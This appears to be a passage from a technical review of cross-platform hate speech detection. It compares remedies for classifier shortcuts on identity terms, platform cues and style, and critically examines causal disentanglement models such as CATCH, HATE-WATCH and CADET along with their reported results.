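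Test labels in a model's training data would inflate its scores. This possibility casts more doubt on the evidence that the gap has narrowed than on the evidence that errors remain. The near-perfect HateCheck results are the most doubtful, since the sentences are short, public and built from repeated templates. Sol's poor three-way score on HateXplain suggests that it had not memorised those labels. Edman and colleagues argue that their comparisons are safe because every version started from the same Qwen model. This supports their ranking of the versions, but the gap they measured could still be too small. If Qwen's training data already included some test labels, leaving out a dataset would not have removed their influence, and the true loss would be larger than five points.

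*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test of GPT-4o on 133 posts from the social network Bluesky, written between January and April 2026, too recently for GPT-4o to have trained on them. It classified 97.7% of them correctly, but only three were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. GPT-4o found one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged one other post, a satire mocking Islamophobic reasoning.

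## Removing shortcuts through data, training and instructions

Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by changing the training posts, changing what the training procedure rewards, or asking a language model several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Most of these remedies work only on cues that someone has already identified, and many make the classifier miss more hate speech.

### Filtering, deleting and masking

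Ramponi and Tonelli compared three ways of changing the training posts. Filtering keeps only the third of the posts on which an ordinary classifier's prediction fluctuated most during training, a method that had improved transfer in other language tasks. Removal deletes the words that the two annotators had marked as spurious. Masking replaces each of those words with the same new symbol. The researchers tested removal and masking separately on the 40 identity terms and the 82 incidental words, and left the test posts unchanged.

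The table shows results for a classifier trained on tweets and tested on Stormfront, and the average over all 12 pairs of different platforms. The false positive rate (FPR) covers only posts that contain identity terms.

| Change to the training posts | Twitter to Stormfront: macro-F1 | FPR | Average of 12 pairs: macro-F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 40.2% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Filtering | 66.0 | 53.0% | 62.9 | 26.0% |
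| Incidental words removed | 65.8 | 54.2% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Incidental words masked | 67.1 | 36.9% | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Identity terms removed | 67.0 | 21.7% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 63.1 | 11.6% | 62.0 | 11.8% |

Filtering made both averages worse and improved macro-F1 in only two of the 12 pairs.

Masking identity terms, which means replacing them with a symbol, prevented more false alarms than removing them. If a term is removed from a hateful post, the classifier has to learn to predict the hateful label from the remaining words, including harmless ones. With masking, it can link the label to the symbol instead, and this link doesn't cause false alarms later because the symbol never occurs in real posts.

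Ramponi and Tonelli offer this only as a hypothesis, but another of their results fits it. When they removed the incidental words from the tweets, the false positive rate on posts with identity terms rose on all three unfamiliar platforms, apparently because the classifier relied more on the identity terms that remained.

On Stormfront, masking identity terms cut the false positive rate by more than two thirds but lowered macro-F1 by 4.6 points. Because false positives fell, the lower score probably means that the classifier missed more hateful posts.

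Training a classifier not to flag posts just for naming minorities can make it fairer to those groups but worse at detecting hate on new platforms. If hateful posts name minorities more often than harmless posts do on both the old and new platforms, this shortcut helps the classifier catch some hate on both. Part of the link between naming a group and hate is also legitimate, since hate speech has to target a group.

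The trade-off between false positives and macro-F1 varies widely between platforms. For a classifier trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, masking reduced the false positive rate from 37.7% to 13.0% but lowered macro-F1 by one point. When the same classifier was tested on Reddit, masking improved both measures. Each figure averages only three runs, and the masked Twitter classifier's macro-F1 on Stormfront had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the size of its drop in macro-F1 is uncertain.

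Removing or masking the incidental words hardly changed average macro-F1. This is weak evidence that such words don't affect transfer, because the list left out platform-specific cues such as "rt". The ranking behind the list also used labelled posts from the platforms later used to test transfer, and a developer moving to a new platform wouldn't have labelled posts from it.

### Changing the labels or the vocabulary

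Masking words can't correct a wrong label, which is a common problem with African-American English (AAE). Garg and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets from the Founta data in white-aligned English. If the rewritten version was labelled harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless too. A classifier trained on the new labels had a lower false positive rate on AAE tweets. However, if GPT-3 softens an insult when rewriting a tweet, real abuse gets a harmless label.

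Another method replaces a sensitive word with a more general one, such as "black" with "color". This can move the shortcut to the new word. If most posts containing "black" were hateful, "color" now predicts the hate label. Garg and colleagues call such side effects bias shift, and point out that tests built around the original word list can miss them.

### Generating posts about every group

If half of the training posts about each group were hateful, the group's name alone would not help predict the label. Hateful posts about many groups are hard to collect, so *PersonaHate* generates them. GPT-4o read posts from the forum 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and described the kind of person who would write each one. The team added general-purpose personas from another collection and selected 2,285 that differed widely from one another.

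Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each persona gave positive or negative views of each of 34 groups. Six AI systems labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four systems labelled it hateful. The team drew a training set of 67,452 texts from these, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group.

After training on this set, DeBERTa-v3, a relatively small model (184 million parameters), reached an average F1 of 77.5 on four outside test sets. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team only prompted, reached 78.6. The generated texts also raised existing detectors' average scores, but one of the four test sets, HateBench, consists of texts that language models wrote about the same 34 groups. The table shows it separately from the three sets of human-written posts.

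| Detector | HateBench: before / after | Human-written posts: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 / 86.8 | 69.6 / 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 / 87.1 | 69.1 / 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 / 87.8 | 73.8 / 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 / 87.1 | 77.1 / 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 / 85.8 | 68.2 / 75.9 |

The first four detectors had already been trained on human-written posts, and they gained little or nothing on such posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa lost 6.2 points on the Davidson tweets. Llama-3.1-8B gained much more, but it had only been prompted before. The generated texts are therefore a useful substitute when a developer has no labelled posts, but they add much less to existing training data.

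Generated texts can also cover new targets quickly. After training on 540 generated texts about six recent topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine, Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 on hate about those topics rose from 61.1 to 72.7.

#### Whether generated text has a style shortcut of its own

Human annotators took 59% of the generated texts for human writing, compared with 77.5% of real posts. But a classifier that cannot recognise machine writing can still learn a style shortcut if a style correlates with the label. The eight language models may have introduced such a correlation, since 18.7% of the texts by Llama-3.1-8B were hateful, compared with 3.6% of those by GPT-4o-mini.

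The team balanced the labels within each group but does not describe doing so within each language model. If it otherwise drew the texts at random, about 19% of the training texts from the three commercial models would be hateful, compared with 55% of those from the five open models. A classifier could then learn to associate the commercial models' phrasing with harmless texts. Balancing the labels within each model would remove this link, but the commercial models generated only about 6,000 hateful texts in total, so the training set would have to shrink or rely mostly on the open models.

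Generating all the texts with a single language model would also avoid the problem, but the resulting classifier transfers less well. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, DeBERTa-v3 averaged 72.4 when one model wrote them all and 76.4 when eight did. The variety of wording seems to help more than any shortcut based on differences between the models hurts.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

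Training can also discourage a classifier from using a word without hiding the word. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty to the usual training error:

total loss = classification error + α × Σ φ(w)².

The sum runs over the identity terms in a post, φ(w) measures how much the word w contributes to the hate score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 if "Muslims" contributes 2 to the score but only 0.025 if it contributes 0.5, so training mainly reduces heavy reliance on identity terms.

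To calculate φ, the researchers repeatedly occluded the word while a language model replaced its neighbours with other plausible words, then averaged the results. This average estimates the word's contribution regardless of its neighbours. The penalty therefore targets the name itself and leaves the classifier freer to use the name when it appears with an attack.

One study trained BERT on posts from Gab and tested it on other Gab posts. To measure false alarms, the study also ran the model on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained one of 25 identity terms, and assumed that none was hateful. The comparison method deleted the terms from the training and test texts.

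| Training | F1 on hateful Gab posts | *New York Times* articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The strong penalty prevented about as many false alarms as deletion but lowered F1 by only about one point, compared with 4.5 points for deletion. Deletion lowered recall from 67% to 60%, whereas with the strong penalty recall was 69% but precision fell. The weak penalty gave a slightly higher F1 than ordinary training, but the difference is small compared with the variation between the ten runs.

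A simpler penalty based on plain occlusion, which leaves the neighbouring words unchanged, reduced F1 to 64.1. That fits the idea that this penalty also penalises legitimate combinations of a name and an attack.

The news articles are a limited test of transfer. They contain no hate speech, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score perfectly, and their edited prose is unlike posts on a new platform.

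The penalty may also have led the classifier to rely more on other incidental words. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average contribution before and after adding the penalty. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20, which the researchers take as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought", which have no obvious connection to hate, also rose into the top 20.

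Garg and colleagues describe two other training methods for the same problem. In the first, developers train a simple classifier, which learns the easy cues, alongside a stronger one to push the stronger one toward other features. They then discard the simple classifier along with the cues it learned. This method reduced false alarms on the Founta tweets but also lowered accuracy and F1.

The second method trains a classifier to predict both whether a comment is toxic and which identity it mentions. It improved overall performance and reduced false alarms without missing more toxic comments, but it needs identity labels for the training comments. It also gave extra weight to harmless comments that mention an identity, which may account for part of the gain.

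### Hiding the platform from the classifier

A penalty on listed words can't deal with a platform that reveals itself through dozens of weak cues. Adversarial training needs no list. One part of the network produces a numerical representation of each post, from which a second part predicts the hate label and a third predicts the platform. The platform predictor learns to guess as well as it can, while the part that produces the representation learns to minimise

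hate error − λ × platform error.

Because of the minus sign, training favors representations that make the platform hard to guess, and λ sets how strongly. Ideally, the representation contains no information about "RT", local slang or typical sentence lengths.

*MultiFOLD* (Arango, Kaghazgaran and colleagues, 2024) combined this objective with training on several labelled datasets and unlabelled posts from the new source. Training began with the labelled posts most similar to the new source and gradually added less similar ones. On five of six datasets, F1 was between 0.5% and 29.7% higher, in relative terms, than with an earlier adaptation method, BERT-DAA. The average relative gain was 6%, but without one dataset it would be below 2%.

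#### When the platform and the label are strongly correlated

Adversarial training can remove genuine evidence of hate if one platform is much more hateful than the other. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 posts from platform A are hateful, compared with 100 of 1,000 from platform B. Even a perfect representation of hate would help predict the platform, because a hateful post is six times as likely to come from A as from B. The adversarial objective therefore pushes the network to discard some information about hate too.

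If it succeeded completely, posts from A and B would have the same mix of representations, so the classifier would have to flag the same share of posts on both platforms. That share would then determine the smallest possible number of errors.

| Share flagged on each platform | Hateful posts missed on A, at least | Harmless posts flagged on B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 0 |
| 35% | 250 | 250 |
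| 60% | 0 | 500 |

The classifier gets at least 500 of the 2,000 posts wrong in every row, although a reader could label all of them correctly. With equal numbers of posts from two platforms, the minimum error rate is half the difference between their shares of hateful posts. For shares like those in the HateXplain data, 75.5% on Gab and 26.5% on Twitter, the minimum would be 24.5%. In practice the platform predictor usually still has some success, so less accuracy is lost, but increasing λ moves the classifier towards this limit.

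One solution is to let the platform predictor compare only posts with the same label. It could still recognise A's hateful posts by their slang, so training would remove the slang, but whether a post is hateful would no longer help it identify the platform. Another solution is to give each platform the same share of hateful posts before training, for example by keeping 100 hateful and 400 harmless posts from each. This breaks the link between the marker and the label, but discards half of the posts, including 500 of the 700 hateful ones.

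Both solutions need labels from every platform, but methods like MultiFOLD are meant for new platforms that have none. If hate is much rarer on the new platform than in the training data, matching the two sets of representations can make the classifier flag too many posts as hateful.

### Training on several sources

Training on posts from several platforms can reduce a classifier's reliance on cues found on only one of them. Shahi and Majchrzak got their best results on YouTube comments, an F1 of 0.74 in English and 0.68 in German, by combining training data from YouTube, Twitter and Gab. The combined data included YouTube comments, so this shows that data from other platforms can supplement a platform's own data but doesn't show that it can replace it.

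Pooling datasets can also create a shortcut, as the two-platform example showed, and it produces contradictory labels when the datasets use different definitions of hate. Multi-task learning reduces this second problem by treating each dataset as a separate task within one model, so the model can learn what the datasets have in common even where their labels conflict. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) tested this by leaving out one dataset at a time, and the method transferred best on seven of nine datasets.

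### Asking ten questions instead of one

Adding a definition to a prompt has had small and inconsistent effects. *xList-Hate* replaces the question of whether a post is hate speech with ten yes-or-no questions, each given to the language model in a separate prompt with a short explanation and examples. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises the group or wishes it harm, and whether the author endorses the message or is only quoting it.

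A decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no branches, then uses the ten answers to classify the post as hateful or not. It learns from labelled posts which of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers count as hateful. Because the answers are its only input, it can't learn that "RT" or "football" predicts hate unless such words affect the language model's answers.

The checklist usually ranked posts better than a single prompt, except with the smallest models. On HateXplain, it raised Mistral 24B's AUC from 0.625 to 0.802. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the checklist method used a tree trained on labelled posts from other datasets.

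Fine-tuning the same model is a stronger alternative. The table shows the average AUC for four of the eight models tested, on four datasets that neither method used for training.

| Model | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech: checklist / fine-tuned | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.684 / 0.851 | 0.569 / 0.788 | 0.659 / 0.789 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.885 / 0.890 | 0.885 / 0.862 | 0.854 / 0.796 |
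| Mistral 24B | 0.897 / 0.910 | 0.901 / 0.658 | 0.863 / 0.809 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.870 / 0.889 | 0.883 / 0.864 | 0.846 / 0.862 |

Across all eight models, the checklist outperformed fine-tuning in only 8 of 24 comparisons. It never did so when the training data was Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three datasets. Its largest advantage was over a fine-tuned Mistral 24B that scored close to chance on HateCheck, so that training run may have failed.

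*xList-Hate* claims that the checklist is consistently more robust, but it measures robustness as the AUC on a new dataset divided by the AUC on the training dataset. A method can therefore score higher because it does badly on the training dataset. When trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the Llama 1B checklist keeps 108% of its AUC on average and the fine-tuned version keeps 99%, yet the fine-tuned version has a higher AUC on every dataset.

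The checklist's questions can also introduce a style shortcut. One post in African-American English used the "-a" form of the n-word in a crude generalisation, and the annotators labelled it harmless. The language model marked the post as dehumanising and as containing a racial slur, and the tree classified it as hateful. *xList-Hate* treats the label as an annotation error, but the annotators may have read the post as in-group talk, and none of the ten questions covers who is speaking to whom. The trees also gave the slur question more weight when the language model was larger, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily reduce this risk.

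The ten answers also require a lot of computation. Mistral 7B took 0.625 seconds per post on one graphics processor. At that speed, checking the roughly 375 million tweets from the single day HateDay covers would take about 2,700 such processors 24 hours.

### Which remedy suits which confound

The safest first step against platform shortcuts is to equalise the share of hateful posts across the training sources, because this removes the correlation between platform cues and hate labels, even for cues nobody has identified. If labels are too scarce for that, adversarial training is an option, provided hate is about equally common on the old and new platforms. Sheth and colleagues instead use disentanglement, which is meant to keep platform-related and hate-related information in separate parts of the representation.

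For target groups, the choice between masking identity terms and penalizing them depends on which error matters more. Masking suits a system that removes posts automatically, where the main danger is wrongly silencing people who mention their own identity. If human moderators review every flag, missed hate is the greater concern, and a penalty is better because it reduces recall less. Both methods need a list of identity terms, which a search tool such as UNMASK could help extend. Training on balanced posts about every group requires no such list, but generated posts should also be balanced across the models that wrote them.

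Style is the hardest confound to remove, because swearing and dialect can't be masked without losing much of the meaning. The most direct remedy is to add harmless posts in the same style to the training data, labelled by people who know how the community uses the language. That requires new annotation for each community, and even annotators from the same group often disagree about reclaimed slurs.

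## Causal models that separate hateful intent from platform, target and style

Adding harmless posts in a community's own style to the training data helps a classifier with that community, but someone has to label new posts for each new community. Disentanglement aims to avoid this by splitting a network's numerical representation of a post into parts that each hold one kind of information. If one part held only the hatred and the others held the platform, target and style, a classifier could use that part alone everywhere.

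Overlapping teams at Arizona State University have built four such models since 2023: PEACE, CATCH, HATE-WATCH and CADET. The argument behind CADET, the newest, has four steps.

1. The platform influences whom people attack, how they write and which posts count as hateful.
2. Behind each post is an intention, hateful or not, that does not vary with the platform and directly causes the label.
3. The text contains enough information to recover that intention separately from platform, target and style.
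4. A classifier that uses only the recovered intention will therefore work on new platforms.

Step 1 is well supported. In the datasets that Sheth and colleagues used for CATCH, the mix of targets differed between Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Some of this difference may come from how researchers chose the posts, but a classifier can use it either way. The other steps are harder to defend.

### PEACE: two fixed cues

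Sheth and colleagues based PEACE on sentiment and aggression, two signs of hate that they expected to hold on every platform, and did not try to recover an intention. They took two existing RoBERTa models, one trained to recognise sentiment and one to recognise aggression, and froze them so that training on the hate speech data would not change them. Each frozen model gives every word in a post an attention weight, which measures how much the model draws on that word. A small network merges the two sets of weights, and PEACE multiplies a third RoBERTa model's representation of the post by the merged weights before classifying the post.

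In the printed formulas, the classifier receives only the representation of a marker that stands for the whole post, multiplied by that marker's weight. If the code follows the formulas, all the information from the frozen models reaches the classifier as a single number.

PEACE still transferred better than the other models. When trained on one of five datasets and tested on another, it averaged a macro-F1 of 0.70 over the 20 combinations, compared with 0.64 for HateBERT. Versions without the cues did 5% to 13% worse, and the aggression cue usually helped more than the sentiment cue. Part of the gain may come from the extra posts used to train the frozen models.

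Sentiment and aggression are doubtful causes of the hate label. Friends trade aggressive mock insults without hating anyone, and a calm sentence can express contempt. On Facebook comments, PEACE made more errors on hate that was offensive but not violent, such as "they breed like grasshoppers", than on calls for violence such as "Quick Bomb it".

### CATCH: separating out the target

CATCH replaces the hand-picked cues with a component that the model learns during training. In its causal graph, an unobserved platform variable influences the target of a post but not the label. The text depends on the target and on a "causal" component, the properties of hate that stay the same whoever the target is. Only this component determines the label, so the target stands in for everything specific to a platform.

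CATCH processes each training post in five steps.

1. RoBERTa turns the post into a list of numbers.
2. Two small networks use the list to set the average and spread of a bell curve for each number in the causal component, and CATCH draws the component at random from those curves.
3. Another small network estimates which of eight kinds of target the post has, such as race, religion or disability.
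4. BART, a model that generates text, tries to reconstruct the post from the two components, which pushes them to retain its content between them.
5. A classifier predicts the hate label from the causal component alone.

The total loss, which training tries to minimise, is

hate error + 0.5 × (reconstruction error + 0.05 × target term + 0.05 × causal term).

The causal term penalises the causal component for departing from a standard bell curve, which limits how much information it can hold. The target term does the same for the target component and adds 0.001 times the error in predicting the annotators' target label. After all the weights are multiplied, the error on target labels has 0.000025 times the weight of the error on hate labels, which is very little for the only training signal that identifies which information belongs to the target.

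No term directly penalises the causal component for also containing the target. The pressure to leave the target out is indirect, because space in that component is limited and BART can get the target from the other component.

The table averages CATCH's macro-F1 over the same four platforms on which the team tested HateBERT and PEACE.

| Model | Training platform | The other three platforms |
|---|---|---|
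| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Sheth and colleagues report average gains of about 3 to 5 points on platforms not used in training. CATCH had the best score in 11 of 12 pairs. The most useful pair is Gab and Twitter, because the same annotators labelled both sets of posts. CATCH scored 0.69 on Twitter after training on Gab and 0.67 in the other direction, while HateBERT scored 0.63 both times.

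CATCH, however, scores lower than HateBERT on the platform used for training. When both were trained and tested on Reddit, CATCH scored 0.86 and HateBERT 0.98. A developer with labelled posts from the platform they want to moderate would therefore do better with HateBERT.

Lower scores on the platform it was trained on and higher scores on other platforms would be expected if CATCH had stopped using some shortcuts, but they don't show that the causal component contains no information about the target group. One could check by training a separate classifier to predict the target group from that component. Sheth and colleagues instead plotted the components in two dimensions and found that posts from different platforms overlapped more than with other models. Posts from two platforms can overlap in such a plot even if the component still contains information about the target group.

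A component with no target information would also be a problem, because the classifier needs to know whether the group is protected. The argument can accommodate this, since RoBERTa reads the whole sentence and could pass on that a post attacks a protected group without identifying the group. However, CATCH's losses don't require that distinction, and the target labels give the kind of group, not whether the post attacks it.

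### HATE-WATCH: doing without target labels

CATCH needs a target label for every training post, but many datasets don't have these labels. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this requirement in *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement*. Their model, HATE-WATCH, has nearly the same graph as CATCH but predicts the target of each post instead of needing a label.

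It gives each guess a weight of

w = 1 − H / log C,

where C is the number of possible targets and H is the entropy of the guess, a measure of how evenly it is spread over them. A guess spread evenly over all targets gets a weight of 0, and a completely certain one gets 1. Only posts with a weight of at least 0.95 count in the next step, which compares pairs of posts. If d is the distance between the target components of two posts, the penalty is d² when the guesses agree and max(0, 2 − d)² when they differ. For two posts 0.5 apart, that is 0.25 or 2.25. Training therefore pulls posts with the same guessed target together and pushes the others apart.

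The model may group posts by topic or swearing and then reinforce that grouping, because no term in the loss ties the groups to race or religion.

Across all 16 combinations of training and test platform, HATE-WATCH had an average macro-F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for PEACE and 0.63 for HateBERT. Excluding the four combinations where the training and test platforms were the same, the averages were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The published table gives CATCH an average of 0.18 because it counts as zeros the 12 combinations CATCH couldn't run for lack of target labels. On the four it did run, CATCH averaged 0.71 and HATE-WATCH averaged 0.69.

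The two papers also report different results for training on YouTube and testing on Gab, the one pair where CATCH had not scored highest. HateBERT scores 0.62 in the CATCH paper and 0.52 in the later one, while CATCH scores 0.56 in both.

Sheth and colleagues also tried target labels from GPT-4, which were wrong for 15% to 20% of posts. With those labels, a model trained on Gab scored 0.71 on Gab and 0.60 on YouTube, compared with 0.81 and 0.65 for HATE-WATCH. They attribute the lower scores to the errors in GPT-4's labels. But the targets HATE-WATCH infers are unlikely to be more accurate, because it has no correct labels to learn from. Its gain may come mostly from the weighting and grouping rather than from identifying targets.

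### CADET: adding style and intention

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (ACM Web Conference, 2026) introduces CADET. CADET's causal graph has seven variables.

| Variable | Meaning | What influences it |
|---|---|---|
| U | The environment: moderation rules, users, political climate | Nothing in the graph |
| M* | The author's true intention | Nothing in the graph |
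| M | The intention as it appears in that environment | U and, presumably, M* |
| T | The target | U |
| S | The style, explicit or implicit | U |
| X | The text | M, T and S |
| Y | The hate label | M* and U |

The graph allows for an author who wants to demean a group but avoids slurs because moderators would delete them. Here the environment changes the author's style but not the true intention. CADET's stated aim is to learn M*, but its network has no separate component for M*. The network has a motivation component and tries to remove the environment's influence from that component.

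1. RoBERTa turns the post into a list of numbers, and small networks derive four components from it: motivation (768 numbers), environment (256 numbers), target and style.
2. CADET mixes the environment component into each of the other three, then uses adversarial training to make the environment hard for an adversary to guess from each mixture.
3. One classifier predicts the hate label from the motivation component alone. Two others predict the target and the style from their own components.
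4. An orthogonality penalty discourages the components from pointing in the same direction. For each pair it is the square of their dot product, after rescaling both to length 1.
5. BART reconstructs the text from all four components.
6. CADET switches the style component from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and leaves the others alone. The hate verdict should stay the same, and switching the style back should allow the network to recover the original text.

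The total loss is a weighted sum of nine terms. Orthogonality has the highest weight, 3, followed by hate classification at 2. The style and adversary terms each have a weight of 1. The terms for target, reconstruction, stable verdicts and recovery of the original each have a weight of 0.5, and a bell-curve penalty like CATCH's has 0.1. Training on all the terms at once proved difficult, so the developers phased in some of them over the first few passes through the data.

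The term for stable verdicts, called the counterfactual loss, is the squared difference between the classifier's outputs before and after the switch:

(C(motivation) − C(motivation after the switch))².

But the printed rule for the switch changes only the style, and the classifier C receives only the motivation, so the two outputs are identical and the loss is always zero. The program may recompute the motivation after the switch, but the formula doesn't include that step.

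### Whether intention settles the label

Even if CADET recovered the true intention perfectly, its own graph would not guarantee transfer, because an arrow runs from the environment to the label. As M* and U are independent in the graph, the chance of a hateful label given the intention in a collection of posts e is

P_e(Y | M*) = Σ_u P(Y | M*, u) × P_e(u).

A new platform has a different mix of environments, P_e(u), so posts with the same intention can be labelled hateful more or less often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts on each of two platforms express contempt for a protected group. All 200 are hate speech under the first platform's rules, but only the 50 that contain a threat are under the second's. A classifier that flags every contemptuous post and no others has a precision of 100% on the first platform and 25% on the second.

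The independence of M* and U is also doubtful, since it requires hateful intentions to be equally common in every environment. Hate was far more common in a random sample of Gab posts than in random English tweets, though the definitions of hate differed. People who want to post hate may choose a site that tolerates it, but the graph has no arrow from intention to environment to represent this.

CADET assumes that the share of hateful intentions is constant and lets the link between intention and label vary. A classifier's ability to transfer depends much more on the link being constant than on the share being constant.

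CADET's developers describe M* as "optimal and robust" for prediction in new environments, citing *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022). Wang and Veitch's conclusion is more conditional. They study data in which a hidden common cause links the label to features that don't affect it. They prove that such data can have only three causal structures, and that what stays constant between environments depends on the structure.

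| Structure | Wang and Veitch's example | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the features | An eye disease changes a photograph of the retina | How the unaffected features are distributed, given the label |
| The features influence the label, and so does the hidden cause | Readers judge whether a product review is helpful | How the unaffected features are distributed |
| The unaffected features are the causes of the label | A doctor predicts a disease from medical tests | The chance of the label, given those features |

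"Unaffected" features are those that spurious factors, such as the lighting in the retina photographs, do not influence. CADET's graph most resembles the product review example, where people's judgements depend partly on the environment and the link between the unaffected features and the label can change. Wang and Veitch warn that, depending on the structure, learning what is invariant may give no guarantee of robustness.

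Having annotators apply a single definition of hate speech to every platform could repair the argument, because the platform would then have no direct influence on the label. That would suit researchers who want to compare hate across platforms. But a moderation team has to apply its own site's rules, so its classifier would need information about those rules as well as the intent behind a post.

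It is also unclear whether hate labels record intent. In *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets and found that most of the guidelines did not explicitly mention intent. They also point out that a person's intent can change over time, which makes it hard to infer from their other posts. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024) lists several datasets that do mention intent. Annotators saw the surrounding conversation for some of these datasets but had no context for others.

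In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had part of a widely used English dataset relabelled with and without context. They argue that single messages are often ambiguous, and that classification with context is harder but closer to real use.

CADET has no labels for intention. Its developers named one component "motivation" for what they hope it contains, but that component learns from the hate label, so it will contain whatever helps predict that label in the training data.

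### Whether the text reveals the intention

A Black user greeting a friend and a racist mimicking that greeting can write the same words. CADET computes all four components from the words, so it can't distinguish the two posts. Better training can't solve this, because the input lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

Even when the text does reflect the intention, separating it from the other factors is difficult. Suppose intention a and style b are independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve, and some process turns them into text. Now define

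a′ = (a + b) / √2 and b′ = (a − b) / √2.

The numbers a′ and b′ are also independent and follow the same bell curves as a and b. Since a and b can be calculated from them, another process could start from a′ and b′ and produce exactly the same texts. Someone who sees only the texts can't tell which pair is the real one, even though a′ is an equal mixture of intention and style.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that, for two or more independent hidden factors, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce the same observations, so a method that separates one set correctly must mix up another. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that even infinite data would not help. The researcher has to add labels or make assumptions about the data and the model.

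The theorem covers only independent factors. The paper's journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says a similar result is likely for related factors, but that separation may still be possible in practice. HATE-WATCH's developers cite this version as their reason for using guessed target labels. Consistent with this, a model they trained on Gab without such labels scored 0.69 on Gab, 12 points below HATE-WATCH.

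#### What CADET's labels leave open

The theorem does not refute CADET, which also learns from labels for hate, style and, where available, target. These labels rule out many of the possible mixtures. But CADET receives no platform labels, so nothing in its training forces the environment component to represent the platform. That component could instead contain sentence length or noise. Noise would even satisfy the adversarial part of the training, because no adversary can predict it.

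If the environment component doesn't contain the platform, removing that component's influence from the motivation component leaves platform shortcuts in place. In the Waseem dataset, "football" and "commentator" predict the hateful label. If CADET were trained on that dataset, these words could enter the motivation component, since they help the hate classifier and no label marks them as part of the environment.

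The orthogonality penalty can't rule this out either. If one component is (x, 0) and another is (0, x), their dot product is zero for every post, yet both contain the same number x.

#### When hidden causes can be recovered

Researchers have proved that hidden causes can be recovered under stronger assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) shows that natural variation between collections of data can sometimes replace experiments. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) go further and recover which hidden factors influence which others, without needing to know which factors change between environments.

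They need enough environments that differ in the right ways. One of their conditions requires 2n + k + 1 environments, where n is the number of hidden factors and k is the number of pairs of factors that remain statistically linked when the other factors are held fixed. Three unrelated factors, each a single number, would require 7 environments. If all three pairs were linked, this condition would require 10, and a second condition would require more.

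The theory of Ng and colleagues also assumes that each factor varies continuously and that a smooth, reversible function turns the factors into the observations. Neither assumption fits hate speech well, because targets are categories and text is made up of separate words. Even when all the conditions hold, a recovered factor may remain mixed with some of its own causes.

Other assumptions reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) describes a setting in which this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden factors. According to the overview in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), a result for linear models requires one perfect intervention per hidden factor in the worst case. A perfect intervention on style would change how people write, regardless of what normally influences their style, without changing their intentions or targets. Under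 CADET's graph, a new moderation policy would not meet this condition, because the environment also influences targets and apparent intentions.

CADET meets none of these conditions in its published tests. It was trained on one dataset at a time, without information about which platform each post came from, and two of the datasets came entirely from Twitter. Even when the data identify the hidden variables, the learned model can still be wrong about what an intervention does, as *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows with an example. Switching CADET's style component is an intervention of this kind, so the results need separate checking.

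Some causal methods avoid the need to infer intent. *Learn from Failure* (2025) uses an ordinary classifier's mistakes to find posts that lack the usual spurious cues. It then trains a new model to represent posts similarly when they have the same label but opposite cues. The paper reports better transfer between implicit hate datasets than earlier methods achieved.

### What CADET's experiments measured

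CADET's graph is about platforms, but its main tests change only the style. The developers divided each of four datasets into explicit and implicit hate, trained on one style and tested on the other. For DynaHate, a set of texts written to fool classifiers, they counted a hateful text as explicit if it contained a slur or similar insult. The table shows the reported F1 scores for training on explicit hate and testing on implicit hate.

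| Model | IsHate | IHC | AbuseEval | DynaHate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.588 |
| PEACE | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.670 |
| HATE-WATCH | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.700 |
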